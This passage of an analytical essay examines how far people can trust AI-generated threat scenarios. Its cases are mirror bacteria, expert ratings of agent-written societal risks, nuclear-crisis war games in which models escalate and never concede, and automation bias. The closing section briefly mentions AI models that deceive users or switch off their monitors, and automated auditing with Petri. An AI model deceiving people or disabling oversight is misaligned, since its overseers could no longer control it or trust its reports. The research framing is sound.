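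Michael Kay, a biochemist and another of the 38, expressed the clearest reservation about the size of the risk. He said in a statement quoted by IFLScience that there wasn't enough information for a definitive estimate. He supported the warning anyway because a mirror cell would be extremely hard to get rid of once someone had made it. The authors also distinguish between what is likely and what is worth risking. They say only that they "cannot rule out" the worst scenario, and they invite other scientists to criticise their analysis.

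### Who has to prove what

Adamala and colleagues argue that mirror organisms should not be created unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not pose extraordinary dangers. This standard is demanding for sceptics. To meet it fully, they would have to show that no important species or ecosystem is vulnerable, which is a completeness claim, without building a mirror bacterium. The people who issued the warning could not safely prove that the bacterium would spread either, so much depends on which side has to provide the proof.

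The authors have a good reason for placing the burden where they do. Let *q* be the probability that creating mirror bacteria leads to a catastrophe, *H* the harm the catastrophe would do, and *B* the benefit that people give up by not creating them. Prohibition is worthwhile if

*qH* > *B*.

The paper argues that *B* is small, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a mirror bacterium. If *H* is a million times as large as *B*, prohibition is worthwhile whenever *q* exceeds one in a million, so the decision does not require Kay's definitive estimate.

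But the same calculation would justify prohibiting almost anything if someone can tell a terrible enough story about it, and an AI system could write many such stories. The checker therefore needs evidence that *q* isn't vanishingly small. For mirror bacteria, experiments on mirror proteins and knowledge of immune systems seem to me to provide that evidence.

### Whether an AI system's warning would get the same attention

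If an AI system had proposed mirror bacteria in a list of 1,000 biological threats, they probably wouldn't have received a 300-page assessment. If 38 experts each spent a month on every item, the list would take more than 3,000 person-years. Somebody would have to choose a few items after a quick reading, and mirror bacteria probably wouldn't be among them, since even a letter in a leading scientific journal didn't prevent the grants of 2019.

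The people who proposed these threats had advantages that an AI system would lack. Horvitz could take his suspicion directly to the chief executives of the DNA suppliers. Ekins and Urbina's team briefed the White House science office, even though nobody had confirmed any new molecule. Scientists who had wanted to build mirror bacteria could say that they had changed their minds. An AI system has no career to risk, and readers have no particular reason to give weight to its worry.

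In software, a stranger can overcome this problem by sending a reproducer. For a biological threat, the closest substitute might be a safe test that an AI system proposes along with the scenario. If real threats are rare, the test, like a human checker, would have to reject nearly all the false ones.

Checkers would need to estimate how often real and unreal threats pass such a test, which is hard with few confirmed threats to compare. They would also need to watch for tests that share an assumption. Ten experiments on different mirror proteins, for example, might all pass for the same reason and still reveal little about how an animal would respond to a whole bacterium. An immunologist could recognise that problem, but only if she first decided the AI system's proposal was worth reading closely.

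## Expert ratings of AI-generated societal risks

Biologists could experiment on single mirror proteins, but no comparable experiment can test the claim that companion chatbots will weaken friendships across a whole society, because nobody can run the same society both with and without the chatbots. Researchers can instead ask experts to read such warnings and give each one a *plausibility rating*, a person's judgement, from reading alone, of how believable or likely a scenario is.

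*Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia et al., 2026) collected more than 3,000 of these assessments. AI agents listed ways four products might harm society, and experts rated each one without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written it.

### From a griefbot to overloaded courts

The agents used the Futures Wheel, a brainstorming method from the early 1970s. Someone writes a new development in the middle of a page, asks "If this occurs, then what happens next?", and writes the answers in a ring around it. Asking the same question about each answer produces a second ring, and the exercise usually stops after a third.

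One path in the study starts from a griefbot, an AI avatar that imitates a dead relative. In the first ring, families include the avatar in their daily conversations. In the second, relatives fall out and sue each other over its misuse. In the third, the lawsuits overload the courts.

The other three products were a companion chatbot, a soft toy that answers children's questions about science, and a "Death App" that would find service providers for people who want to end their lives. The chatbot is already widely used, the toy and the griefbot exist in early versions, and the Death App is only an idea. The researchers included it to test whether AI agents could foresee harms from a technology so new that people struggle to imagine its effects.

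Six agents worked on each product separately. Each was a copy of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, told to be alarmed, sceptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic or enthusiastic about AI. (In a trial without these attitudes, over 90% of the consequences in the last ring were harmful.) The agents then sorted their own consequences into risks and benefits, and another model removed duplicates.

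The researchers ran this process 30 times for each product. A run for the toy produced an average of 86 consequences, including 32 risks, or 27 after removing duplicates. For the griefbot, the averages were 110, 58 and 47. Each run took about two minutes and cost around seven cents.

Few new risks appeared after about 20 runs, but the agents had missed some. None of the risks sent to the raters was environmental, although the two specialists who later reviewed the toy's risks thought of the electronic waste from millions of discarded toys.

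### What the experts were asked, and how they answered

Fröhling and colleagues recruited 170 experts through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The experts were managers, designers, developers, lawyers and healthcare workers who used AI in their jobs. Each rated 12 to 16 of the agents' risks, so each risk received about 21 ratings. Each risk appeared on a card with its possible impact, the product and a definition of "systemic". Roughly, a risk is systemic if it could significantly affect international markets, public health, safety, rights or society as a whole, and could spread widely.

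For comparison, 84 people filled in Futures Wheels of their own. Half were experts in a relevant field and half were laypeople. Thirty-six of them could ask an AI system for suggestions. Another 120 experts rated 89 of the resulting risks on the same cards.

The experts judged 93% of the agents' risks to be systemic. On scales from 1 to 5, average likelihood ranged from 3.57 for the griefbot to 3.84 for the toy, and average severity ranged from 3.51 to 3.70. Fröhling and colleagues describe these risks as at least "likely", which is generous, since the likelihood averages fall between the scale's midpoint of 3 and the rating for "likely".

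The next table compares the risks the agents generated with those from people who had no AI help. It uses the study's detailed results, which differ slightly from the summary figures above and leave out the chatbot.

| Experts' average rating | Toy: agents / people | Griefbot: agents / people | Death App: agents / people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic | 86% / 68% | 78% / 52% | 78% / 63% |
| Likelihood | 3.79 / 3.71 | 3.71 / 3.12 | 3.79 / 3.81 |
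| Plausible | 3.81 / 4.06 | 3.86 / 3.57 | 3.73 / 4.04 |
| "I have not heard about it before" | 2.88 / 3.11 | 2.95 / 2.78 | 2.88 / 2.98 |
| Present only in this product | 3.02 / 3.54 | 2.82 / 2.91 | 2.87 / 3.54 |

The agents' clearest advantage was in producing systemic risks, but the researchers had asked them to do so. The instructions for the third ring defined a systemic consequence, told the agents to name a significant impact, and told them to state both as present certainties rather than possibilities. The 93% therefore partly measures how well the agents followed instructions.

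The selection of raters may have raised it further. Before starting, each expert had to say whether one example risk was systemic. The correct answer was "yes", and the researchers dropped anyone who said "no". This check removed people who hadn't understood the definition, but not those who would have said "yes" to anything.

The raters judged the agents' risks no more novel than people's, except for the griefbot, where the difference was small. On average, they neither agreed nor disagreed that they had never heard of the agents' risks. These ratings only weakly support the idea that AI systems propose threats people would have missed. Fröhling and colleagues caution that language models extrapolate from past writing, so the risks they propose are not truly "unknown unknowns".

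Fröhling and colleagues write in their abstract that experts' own risks were judged more likely than the agents', but the detailed ratings in the table don't support this. They also give the number of agent risks as 103 in some places and 110 in others. Their published lists contain 103, while their breakdown by topic adds up to 110, which is also the number of risks for which they report ratings.

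| Product | In the published list | Rated | Published as a share of rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 21 | 25 | 84% |
| Toy | 27 | 27 | 100% |
| Griefbot | 31 | 32 | 97% |
| Death App | 24 | 26 | 92% |
| Total | 103 | 110 | 94% |

The paper doesn't explain the gap, but the lists probably leave out seven risks that most raters didn't consider systemic. The four percentages in the last column average 93%, the same as the overall share of systemic risks in the study. Counting a risk as systemic when most raters said it was would also explain how the share could be 93% when individual raters called risks systemic only 78% to 86% of the time. If about four in five raters call a typical risk systemic, nearly every risk will get a majority.

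### Five reasons to reject a risk

Fröhling and colleagues also interviewed seven specialists, whom they call domain leaders, for 45 to 90 minutes each. The group included a designer of educational technology with over 30 years' experience, a bioethicist and several researchers on death and mourning. Four were doctoral students, so "leaders" may overstate their seniority, but they knew the subjects better than most of the 170 online raters would have. The specialists reviewed 85 agent risks (27 for the toy, 32 for the griefbot and 26 for the Death App) and judged about 75% of them systemic.

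The specialists often disagreed with each other. One accepted 15 of the Death App's 26 risks (58%) and another accepted 24 (92%), so they disagreed about at least nine. For the griefbot, three specialists accepted 53%, 72% and 78% of its risks.

The study doesn't measure agreement among the 170 experts. The likelihood ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, compared with 1.4 if people had picked numbers from 1 to 5 at random. But this spread reflects both disagreement about the same risk and real differences between risks. The only formal agreement score for people, 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect, comes from three of the authors sorting consequences into risks and benefits, a much easier task.

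The specialists gave five kinds of reason for setting a risk aside.

1. It applied to any AI system. One said of data breaches that "it's anything with AI".
2. The product wouldn't cause it. Another doubted that griefbots could bring about "a collapse of social cohesion".
3. It was too vague. "Changes in family values" could mean almost anything.
4. It affected individuals or families, not society. Quarrels between relatives about assisted dying were one example.
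5. It didn't look like a harm. One specialist couldn't see what was bad about an expansion of international health services.

Only the second reason is about whether the threat is real. The other four concern its wording, its scale or whether it belongs on the list, and a specialist can apply them without knowing anything about how griefbots affect people. These four reasons are still useful for *triage*, which means sorting incoming reports before anyone acts on them.

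The specialists described the agents' list as broad, and one said it contained "a few risks that I never thought about in this way". They then added 19 more risks (six for the toy, six for the griefbot and seven for the Death App). They worried that children would grieve when a company discontinued a toy they loved, that criminals could use data about a death for blackmail, that a grey market in drugs would form around the Death App, and that local governments might use the app to pressure vulnerable people.

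In one of the 19, a specialist asked what would happen if a child told the toy that someone was harming them, and whether the school or the police would ever find out. A tester could say this to the toy and see whether it alerts anybody. The agents' closest equivalents were items like "Population-wide relational dysfunctions become pervasive", for which it's hard to think of any test. Because the researchers asked for risks at the scale of a whole society, they got risks that nobody could check, though a small, concrete failure within one of them might have been easy to check.

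### No outcome to compare with

The experts judged whether the risks were believable, but nobody observed whether any of them came true, so the study can't show how many of the agents' risks are real. A high score for "systemic" doesn't show that a risk is real either. It measures how far a harm would spread if it happened, so even a very implausible risk could score high.

The study also can't give a false acceptance rate, since none of the risks was known to be unreal. But the specialists' decisions put a limit on it. Suppose that keeping a risk on the list counts as accepting it, and let *p* again be the share of risks that are real. If the specialists accepted 75% of all the risks, and accepted every real one, then the share of unreal risks they accepted was

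(0.75 − *p*) / (1 − *p*).

Let *p* be the share of the agents' risks that are real. If the specialists accepted every real risk, they also accepted 69% of the unreal ones if *p* is 20%, or 50% if *p* is 50%. If they missed some of the real risks, the rate was higher. So either most of the agents' risks are real or the specialists accepted at least half of the unreal ones. They may not have meant to judge whether the risks were real, but a company that used the shortened list as a list of threats would be accepting unreal risks at the same rate.

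The likelihood ratings are hard to believe if "likely" means more than an even chance. The griefbot's list includes the collapse of legal and moral frameworks for personal identity, an overload of courts worldwide, and severe obstacles to the global adoption of AI. If each of the 31 published risks had a 50% chance, we should expect this one type of product to cause 15 or 16 of them, whether or not the risks are independent. The raters probably meant something weaker, such as "I can see how this might happen".

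Researchers could easily test this by taking risks that the agents wrote for the griefbot, presenting some of them as risks of the toy, and asking new experts to rate them. If "courts worldwide face overload" scored as well for a talking toy as for a griefbot, the ratings would depend on how the sentence sounds and not on any link between the product and the harm. Researchers still wouldn't learn which of the griefbot's own risks are real.

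Style can still influence ratings when the source of each risk is hidden. The agents wrote like management consultants, while one layperson wrote that "Children will remain stupid". A rater who wasn't told the source could still have guessed it, and could have preferred the more professional writing.

### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

Two experiments on research ideas give a better sense of how far plausibility ratings can be trusted, because the researchers later found out how the ideas turned out. The first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), asked 49 specialists in language technology to write one idea each for a study on prompting, the wording of instructions to a language model so that it performs better. An AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. The researchers used a language model to put all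 the ideas into one style. In a small test, experts could then tell AI ideas from human ones only half the time, no better than guessing.

Seventy-nine experts then wrote 298 reviews without knowing who had produced each idea. They rated the AI system's ideas as more novel than the specialists' and perhaps slightly less feasible. Si and colleagues warned that even experts struggle to judge ideas on paper, and proposed carrying the ideas out.

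In the second experiment, reported in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 of the ideas, 19 from people and 24 from the AI system, to 43 researchers. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on their idea and wrote a short paper on the results. They could adjust details such as the choice of dataset, but not the method itself. Another 58 experts wrote 181 blind reviews of the finished projects. The table gives the average scores out of 10 for the 43 ideas.

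| Score | Human ideas: on paper | Human ideas: carried out | AI ideas: on paper | AI ideas: carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure when judged by reading alone, but lower on every measure after the work was done. The human ideas' final lead could be chance, because with only 43 projects it is not statistically significant. The AI ideas' scores also fell more than the human ideas' scores, and that difference is significant on all four measures. This result matters more here because it shows that reading alone had made the AI ideas look better than they were.

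Reviewers who saw only the written ideas often assumed the most important part, that the experiments would work. One wrote of an AI idea that "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Reviewers of the finished projects could look at the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that the earlier reviewers had overlooked. Someone reading a threat scenario can easily make a similar assumption by accepting that each step happens and then judging whether the outcome would be bad.

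Six of the AI ideas also proposed having people, such as native speakers of several languages, evaluate the results. This was impractical, so the researchers who carried out the ideas used automatic scoring instead. But this change explains little of the fall, because the result held when Si and colleagues left those six ideas out.

Selection may be another reason. The AI system wrote 4,000 ideas on each topic, of which only about 5% remained after near-duplicates were removed. Si and colleagues then ranked the rest with a program they had chosen for its ability to predict which papers a conference would accept. Reviewers saw either the top-ranked ideas or ones the first author had picked from the pool. The human specialists submitted one idea each. The AI ideas had therefore been selected much more strongly for looking good to reviewers, which is the problem Wentworth raised about choosing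 research proposals by their appeal.

Plausibility ratings did better on the human ideas, whose average scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness hardly changed. But an average can stay the same even when many individual scores are far too high or too low. For most measures, an idea's score on paper was only weakly correlated with its score afterward, and AI ideas rated more exciting on paper tended to be rated less exciting afterward.

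These numbers should not be applied directly to threats. The experiments covered one kind of research, 23 of the 66 people who began a project didn't finish, and different reviewers gave the two sets of scores. Newer AI systems may also produce better ideas. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, from July 2026, still describes AI ideas as seemingly novel but often less feasible or well grounded, though it bases this on earlier studies, including work by Si's group.

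But the reviewers had several advantages over anyone who rates societal risks. They knew their field well, they had seen many similar ideas succeed or fail, and the projects took months instead of decades. If they still overrated the AI ideas, there is little reason to expect more accurate ratings of societal risks, such as how griefbots will affect the courts.

Costs also help explain why most studies stop at ratings. Si and colleagues paid $25 for each review of a written idea, but about $2,700 in wages and bonuses, plus computing costs, to have one idea carried out. Researchers could not run the equivalent experiment for a societal risk, whatever their budget.

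### Why detail persuades

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described one way in which reading misleads people. They told people about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who as a philosophy student cared deeply about discrimination. Then they asked which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the second. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second can't be more probable than the first. This mistake is called the *conjunction fallacy*. In symbols, for any two events *A* and *B*,

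P(*A* and *B*) ≤ P(*A*).

Extra detail makes a story easier to picture and therefore more believable, even though each added detail is one more thing that could turn out false. Professional forecasters also make the mistake of rating a more detailed story as more likely. In the early 1980s, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of them how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the United States would break off relations with the Soviet Union, and asked another group only about the break in relations. The first group gave the higher probability, presumably because the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

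A threat scenario is often a chain of steps, all of which must happen. Its probability is the probability of the first step, multiplied by that of the second given the first, and so on. If there are ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance, the scenario has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A reader who finds every step very likely may well feel the same about the whole scenario, although it will probably not happen.

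Each risk the agents generated was a chain of four links: a first consequence, a second, a systemic consequence and its impact. The experts' cards showed the product and only the last two links, so raters had to imagine the first two or take them for granted. If each link has a 90% chance given the links before it, the whole chain has a 66% chance. At 70% per link, the figure is 24%, and at 50% it is 6%.

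Multiplying the chances of each step can also make a danger look too small. The steps may not be independent, as with mirror bacteria. A harm can also be likely even if each story about it is unlikely, because it can happen in many ways and their chances add up. A child's report of abuse could go unheard because the toy misunderstands it, because the company stores it and nobody reads it, or because an employee reads it and doesn't know whom to call. A checker should therefore estimate the chance of the outcome separately from the chance of the particular story.

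Lists create a similar problem, because naming the parts of a category can make the whole seem more likely. When psychologists asked people how likely an American was to die of cancer, of a heart attack or of some other natural cause, the average answers were 18%, 22% and 33%, which add up to 73%. Other people, asked about natural causes as a whole, said 58%. Twenty-seven descriptions of what an AI toy might do to society could likewise make the toy seem more dangerous than a single question about it would.

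The specialists were right to reject vague risks, since a threat scenario has to be specific enough for someone to judge. But the detail that makes it possible to check a scenario also makes it more persuasive to people who don't check it. A tester can use the detail in the scenario about the toy and the abused child, while most of the detail in a 20-year story about the decline of democracy only helps the reader picture it.

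### What an unproven list is good for

Defenders of AI-assisted foresight can reply that it is too early to expect proof. Fröhling and colleagues propose that agents generate a wide range of candidate risks and that experts judge them, and they warn that people may mistake polished output for a validated assessment. Several of their specialists said that starting from a list spared them the "blank-page problem" and left them more time to sort and rank.

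Some evidence also suggests that AI-written scenarios help people think of a wider range of harms. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2026), people who read AI-generated stories about medical AI named harms of all 17 types in the study and spread their answers fairly evenly. Among people who hadn't read the stories, 79.1% of the answers were about privacy and well-being. The study did not measure whether the harms were real, and the conjunction fallacy distorts probability judgments most when scenarios are told as vivid stories. It may be wise to use the stories when looking for threats and set them aside before estimating probabilities.

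The defenders are right about decisions in which a mistake does little harm. A toy company deciding what to test next can work from an unproven list, because the tests will show which items are real problems. If half of them aren't, the company has lost a few days. It can also take simple precautions without waiting for a test, such as writing down what staff must do when a child reports abuse, or giving families several months' notice before it switches a toy off.

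Ranking the risks is harder. A regulator that can work on only three of the toy's 27 risks needs to know which are most likely and most serious, but ratings that cluster between "neither likely nor unlikely" and "likely" do little to help it choose. A company assessing likelihood under the EU's code of practice could report an average of 3.79 out of 5, but that average doesn't measure how often the harm would happen.

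The list is weakest as grounds for decisions that are expensive or hard to reverse, such as banning a product or declaring it safe. A country shouldn't decide whether to permit a Death App based on the agents' risks, but its legislators could use them to choose what to investigate. Some places where assisted dying is legal publish yearly figures on who uses it and why. Those figures could show whether poor or isolated people are already over-represented, which bears directly on the fear that the app would put pressure on them. They can't show what the app would change.

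For products already on the market, researchers could turn the rated risks into forecasts. "Traditional social support networks weaken globally" is too vague to be proved wrong. A usable version would name a survey question about close friendships, a country, a year and the size of the decline. It would also compare heavy users of companion chatbots with similar people who don't use them. But lonely people may be more likely to use chatbots, so the researchers would need to follow the same people over time. After a few years, they could count how many of an AI system's forecasts had come true and compare the count with the scores experts had given them.

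## AI-generated scenarios in a nuclear crisis

Researchers could turn a warning about griefbots into a forecast and wait a few years to see whether it came true. A government that fears a nuclear attack has to decide how to respond before the event, and its decision may change what happens. The threat also depends on what an adversary intends. Satellites can show that a country has moved its missiles out of their bases, but not why, and the country's leaders may not have decided what to do next.

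Armed forces already use AI systems to combine satellite images, intercepted messages and other intelligence. Newer systems can also write scenarios about what an opponent wants and how a crisis might escalate. Johnson (2026), who studies nuclear strategy at the University of Aberdeen, calls this *synthetic foresight* and argues in *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink* that it could make a crisis more dangerous.

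### How a scenario could help cause a war

Johnson describes three mechanisms. One is that extreme escalation comes to seem normal. If an AI system frequently produces scenarios in which China responds to American naval movements near Taiwan with nuclear weapons, planners who read them may begin to treat this as a realistic prospect and write it into their plans, even if nothing in the historical record supports it. Johnson thinks language models tend to produce such scenarios because scholars have written much more about escalation than about crises that ended quietly.

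A commentary from the Irregular Warfare Center adds that if an AI system favours a pre-emptive strike in six of ten simulations, planners will use that number when they assess real threats. But the number measures how often the AI system favours a strike. Running 10,000 simulations would make that measurement more precise but would provide no more information about the adversary.

Another mechanism is that people read ambiguous acts as hostile. In 2025 Iran answered American strikes by attacking a US base in Qatar in a way that avoided casualties, and human analysts recognised this as restraint. Johnson suspects that an AI system might have recorded it simply as aggression, though he doesn't report testing one. Some experimental evidence suggests that machines affect how people judge an adversary. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024)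 describes an experiment using a scenario in which an adversary's weapon killed Americans by accident. Participants were more willing to retaliate if the weapon used AI than if only a human operator was involved.

In the last mechanism, each side makes its own scenarios come true by responding to them. Johnson illustrates this with a story set in 2028. An American AI system gives an 82% probability of Chinese missile strikes within 96 hours, so US forces raise their alert level. A Chinese system classifies the alert as preparation for an attack and gives a probability of 91%. China mobilises its missile brigades, and the American system raises its estimate to 95%.

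This story is fiction, and so is a similar one about India and Pakistan. Johnson developed both with the help of language models, including ChatGPT. They show how such a spiral could work, but they are not evidence that a real system would issue these warnings or that officers would act on them.

The American system in the story also makes a mistake that a careful checker could catch. If China would mobilise after an American alert whether or not it had planned an attack, its mobilisation is not evidence of a plan, and the estimate should have stayed at 82%.

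Johnson accepts that AI can also calm a crisis. He mentions reports that analytic tools helped clarify activity at Pakistani bases during a recent crisis with India, reducing the risk that someone would mistake routine movements for nuclear preparations.

### Why planners might want more scenarios

The international relations scholars Holmes and Wheeler think AI could help leaders see a crisis from their opponent's side. A frightened president may see only one explanation for a missile test, and an AI system could suggest others, such as that the opponent wants to deter an attack or look strong at home. Holmes and Wheeler value AI's unemotional perspective but want people to keep control because AI can't experience fear or trust, according to *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, Scimex's press summary of their paper. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*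 (2025) is more sceptical and lists interpreting an adversary's intentions among the tasks that need human insight and empathy.

Others defend AI scenarios as a way to plan for more contingencies. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that AI's value would lie in mapping many plausible routes to escalation, with the losses and risks of each, and that people shouldn't judge it by whether it predicts who will use nuclear weapons. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, also wants the US military to use language models to understand escalation, while keeping people in charge of launch decisions.

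Human analysts have a reason not to forecast unlikely disasters. Such forecasts usually turn out wrong and may damage an analyst's career. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter found that American analysts were reluctant to make bold assertions before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941. An AI system has no career to protect, which could be an advantage when analysts are keeping quiet about a threat.

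### Whether simulated opponents behave like real ones

An AI system's account of an opponent is more useful if it resembles how people behave. Nobody can compare AI systems with leaders in a real nuclear war, so researchers use war games. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play in 48 teams. The teams advised a US president whose carrier group faced a crowd of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and later responded after an American automated weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Three OpenAI models then simulated similar teams.

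The game offered 21 possible actions. For 16 of them, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose the action. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, the newest of the three models. With only 48 human teams, the researchers could have missed some differences.

The models were worse at representing particular people. Simulated team members rarely disagreed, and teams of "strict pacifists" acted much like teams of "aggressive sociopaths". This is a serious fault in a tool for understanding an opponent, because the outcome may depend on the character of the opposing leader. Lamparth and colleagues expected more capable models to produce better discussions.

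Newer models still chose differently from people. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and options as American graduate students in four simulations, including crises over Taiwan and Greenland. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time. In the second round, which only three of the simulations had, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. This was little or no better than chance, since each decision had three to six options and random choices would match the students' 17% to 33% of the time.

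The students were not experts, and another group of students might have chosen differently. But the result gives little reason to think a model can predict how people will act as a crisis develops. The models also agreed with each other slightly more than with the students, so agreement among several AI systems may reflect similar training rather than independent judgment.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated longer crises without human players. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. In each turn, a model predicted its opponent's next action, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

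King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports that tactical nuclear weapons, meant for battlefield use, were fired in 95% of the games. A model deliberately chose all-out war only once. But no model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side, even when losing.

A planner who relied on these models to list ways out of a crisis would miss some important ones. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ended with concessions. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba, and the United States promised not to invade and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey.

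Payne's models often predicted each other well but failed at some critical moments. In one game, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly done less than it threatened. Shortly before the deadline, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would mobilise its conventional forces and again stop short of using nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which a random accident built into the game turned into all-out war. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one. The two sets of games also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

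AI systems can be less aggressive than human players. In a December 2023 Taiwan game described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), the human team consistently escalated while the AI team played defensively. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran all his simulations in English and asks whether prompts in other languages could make models more restrained.

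*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which tested eight models on a dispute over Greenland, cautions that such simulations reproduce patterns in the training data about how leaders are expected to behave, not the psychology of real leaders. War games with people have a similar limitation because the players know that nobody will die. A model that matched the experts perfectly might therefore still be wrong about how a president would act.

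### Warnings that prevent their own confirmation

Suppose an AI system warns that an adversary is preparing to attack, the government puts its forces on alert, and no attack comes. The alert may have deterred the attack, or the adversary may never have planned one. The intelligence scholar Michael Handel called this problem the "paradox of the self-negating prophecy".

The table gives an invented example of 1,000 similar crises. In 200 of them, the adversary plans to attack. An alert reduces the share of planned attacks that go ahead from 90% to 20%, but it also frightens 5% of the other adversaries into attacking.

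| What people see | Attack was planned | No attack was planned |
|---|---|---|
| No alert, then an attack | 180 | 0 |
| No alert, then peace | 20 | 800 |
| Alert, then an attack | 40 | 40 |
| Alert, then peace | 160 | 760 |

Before anyone acts, there is a 20% chance that the adversary plans to attack. If the government does nothing and peace holds, that chance falls to about 2%, so the government has learned a lot. If it raises the alert and peace holds, the chance falls only to about 17%. If the alert is followed by an attack, there is an even chance that the adversary did not plan to attack until it saw the alert.

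In this example the alerts are worthwhile because they reduce attacks from 180 to 80. But a government could discover this only by comparing hundreds of similar crises, and there have been very few nuclear crises. Archives sometimes reveal later what an adversary intended, but historians may disagree about what they show. For example, historians still dispute how seriously Soviet leaders took the possibility that Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise, was cover for a real attack.

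A government worried about missing an attack could make its warning system more sensitive, but it would then get more false alarms. Suppose an adversary is preparing to attack in ten of 1,000 periods of tension. If the system detects 90% of the preparations and gives a false alarm in 5% of the other periods, about 15% of its alarms are correct. If the government adjusts it to detect 99%, and false alarms rise to 20%, only about 5% are correct. The system then detects about one more planned attack but gives nearly 150 more false alarms.

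The political scientist Richard Betts pointed out that frequent false alarms also make people less responsive to warnings, which undoes part of the gain. The false acceptance rate for warnings about intentions is also hard to measure, because officials who act on a warning may never learn whether it was false.

### Months to check, or minutes

These problems matter less when people use scenarios for planning. In an AI-generated scenario, for example, an adversary might blind an early-warning radar and its backup with one cyberattack before launching its missiles, because both depend on the same electrical substation. A planner with a few months can check the wiring and have a generator installed. She doesn't need to know whether anyone intends such an attack, and installing a generator doesn't threaten anyone.

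Suppose both radars fail during a crisis, before anyone has installed the generator. An officer who remembers the scenario may think the attack has begun, although the substation may just have caught fire. He has only minutes to decide what caused the failure and what the adversary intends, and the wrong response could start a war. The planner could help him by listing innocent explanations beside the hostile one, with a quick way to check each, such as a direct line to the substation's operators.

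France, China, the United Kingdom and the United States have said that they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons, according to Horowitz (2026). But the people who make those decisions could still receive AI-generated assessments and might defer to them too readily, a tendency known as *automation bias*.

Chivvis and Kavanagh asked specialists in technology and the region to think through a Chinese blockade of Taiwan with the help of a hypothetical AI assistant that could recommend military actions. The specialists were slow to defer to it and immediately wanted to know why it recommended what it did and how its advice compared with that of the people in the room. Johnson cites this as an exercise in which leaders delayed their decisions, but it was a workshop without leaders or a working AI system. One participant compared having an AI system at the table to having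 Henry Kissinger there, and Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that officials might hesitate to challenge an adviser with that sort of reputation.

In a student's survey experiment, 113 people, most without relevant expertise, judged five imaginary crises with North Korea and had less than two minutes for each. They saw 25 warning indicators, and some also saw an assessment that supposedly came from an AI system. In the last crisis, the indicators suggested little danger, but the assessment gave a 67% chance of a nuclear launch and recommended striking first.

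Among people whose AI system had been reliable in the first four crises, 31.4% launched nuclear weapons, compared with 8.8% of those without AI advice and 9.1% of those who had seen the AI system make an obvious mistake earlier. These percentages correspond to 11, three and four people, so the exact rates are very uncertain. Nobody received the same advice from a human expert, so some of the deference may not have been specific to AI. Still, the 11 people in the first group launched despite having the evidence against the warning in front of them.

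A second AI system might not have helped. When the student gave GPT-4 the same task, it launched in the last crisis in four of ten runs when advised by an AI system that had been reliable, but never when it had no AI advice.

Showing officers an AI system's mistakes during training may be an easy remedy. However, the last crisis tested only how they responded to a bad warning, and people who have learned to distrust an AI system might also ignore a good warning. Horowitz describes "trust gaps" that can open when technology improves faster than people's trust in it.

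People have sometimes checked a machine's warning well in very little time. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to begin with many more. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* includes the incident among its examples of human judgment averting disaster. This warning was easier to check than one about intentions, because missiles in flight would soon have appeared on ground radar. Petrov would have had no such instrument for checking a report that the United States was planning to attack the following week.

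## Anticipating the strategies of more capable AI systems

People can check some threats from AI systems themselves, such as a model that deceives its users or switches off the software that monitors it, by testing the models repeatedly. A developer can put a fresh copy of its model in an invented situation, watch what it does, and start again with another copy to see how often it behaves that way. Nobody can rerun a crisis like this with a foreign government to count how often it attacks.

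Developers can test only the models they have, but the strategies they most need to foresee may come from stronger models that nobody has built yet.

### Audits by AI systems

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that uses AI systems to test other AI systems (Anthropic, *Petri*, 2025).

1. A researcher writes a *seed*, a short description of a situation and the behaviour to look for.
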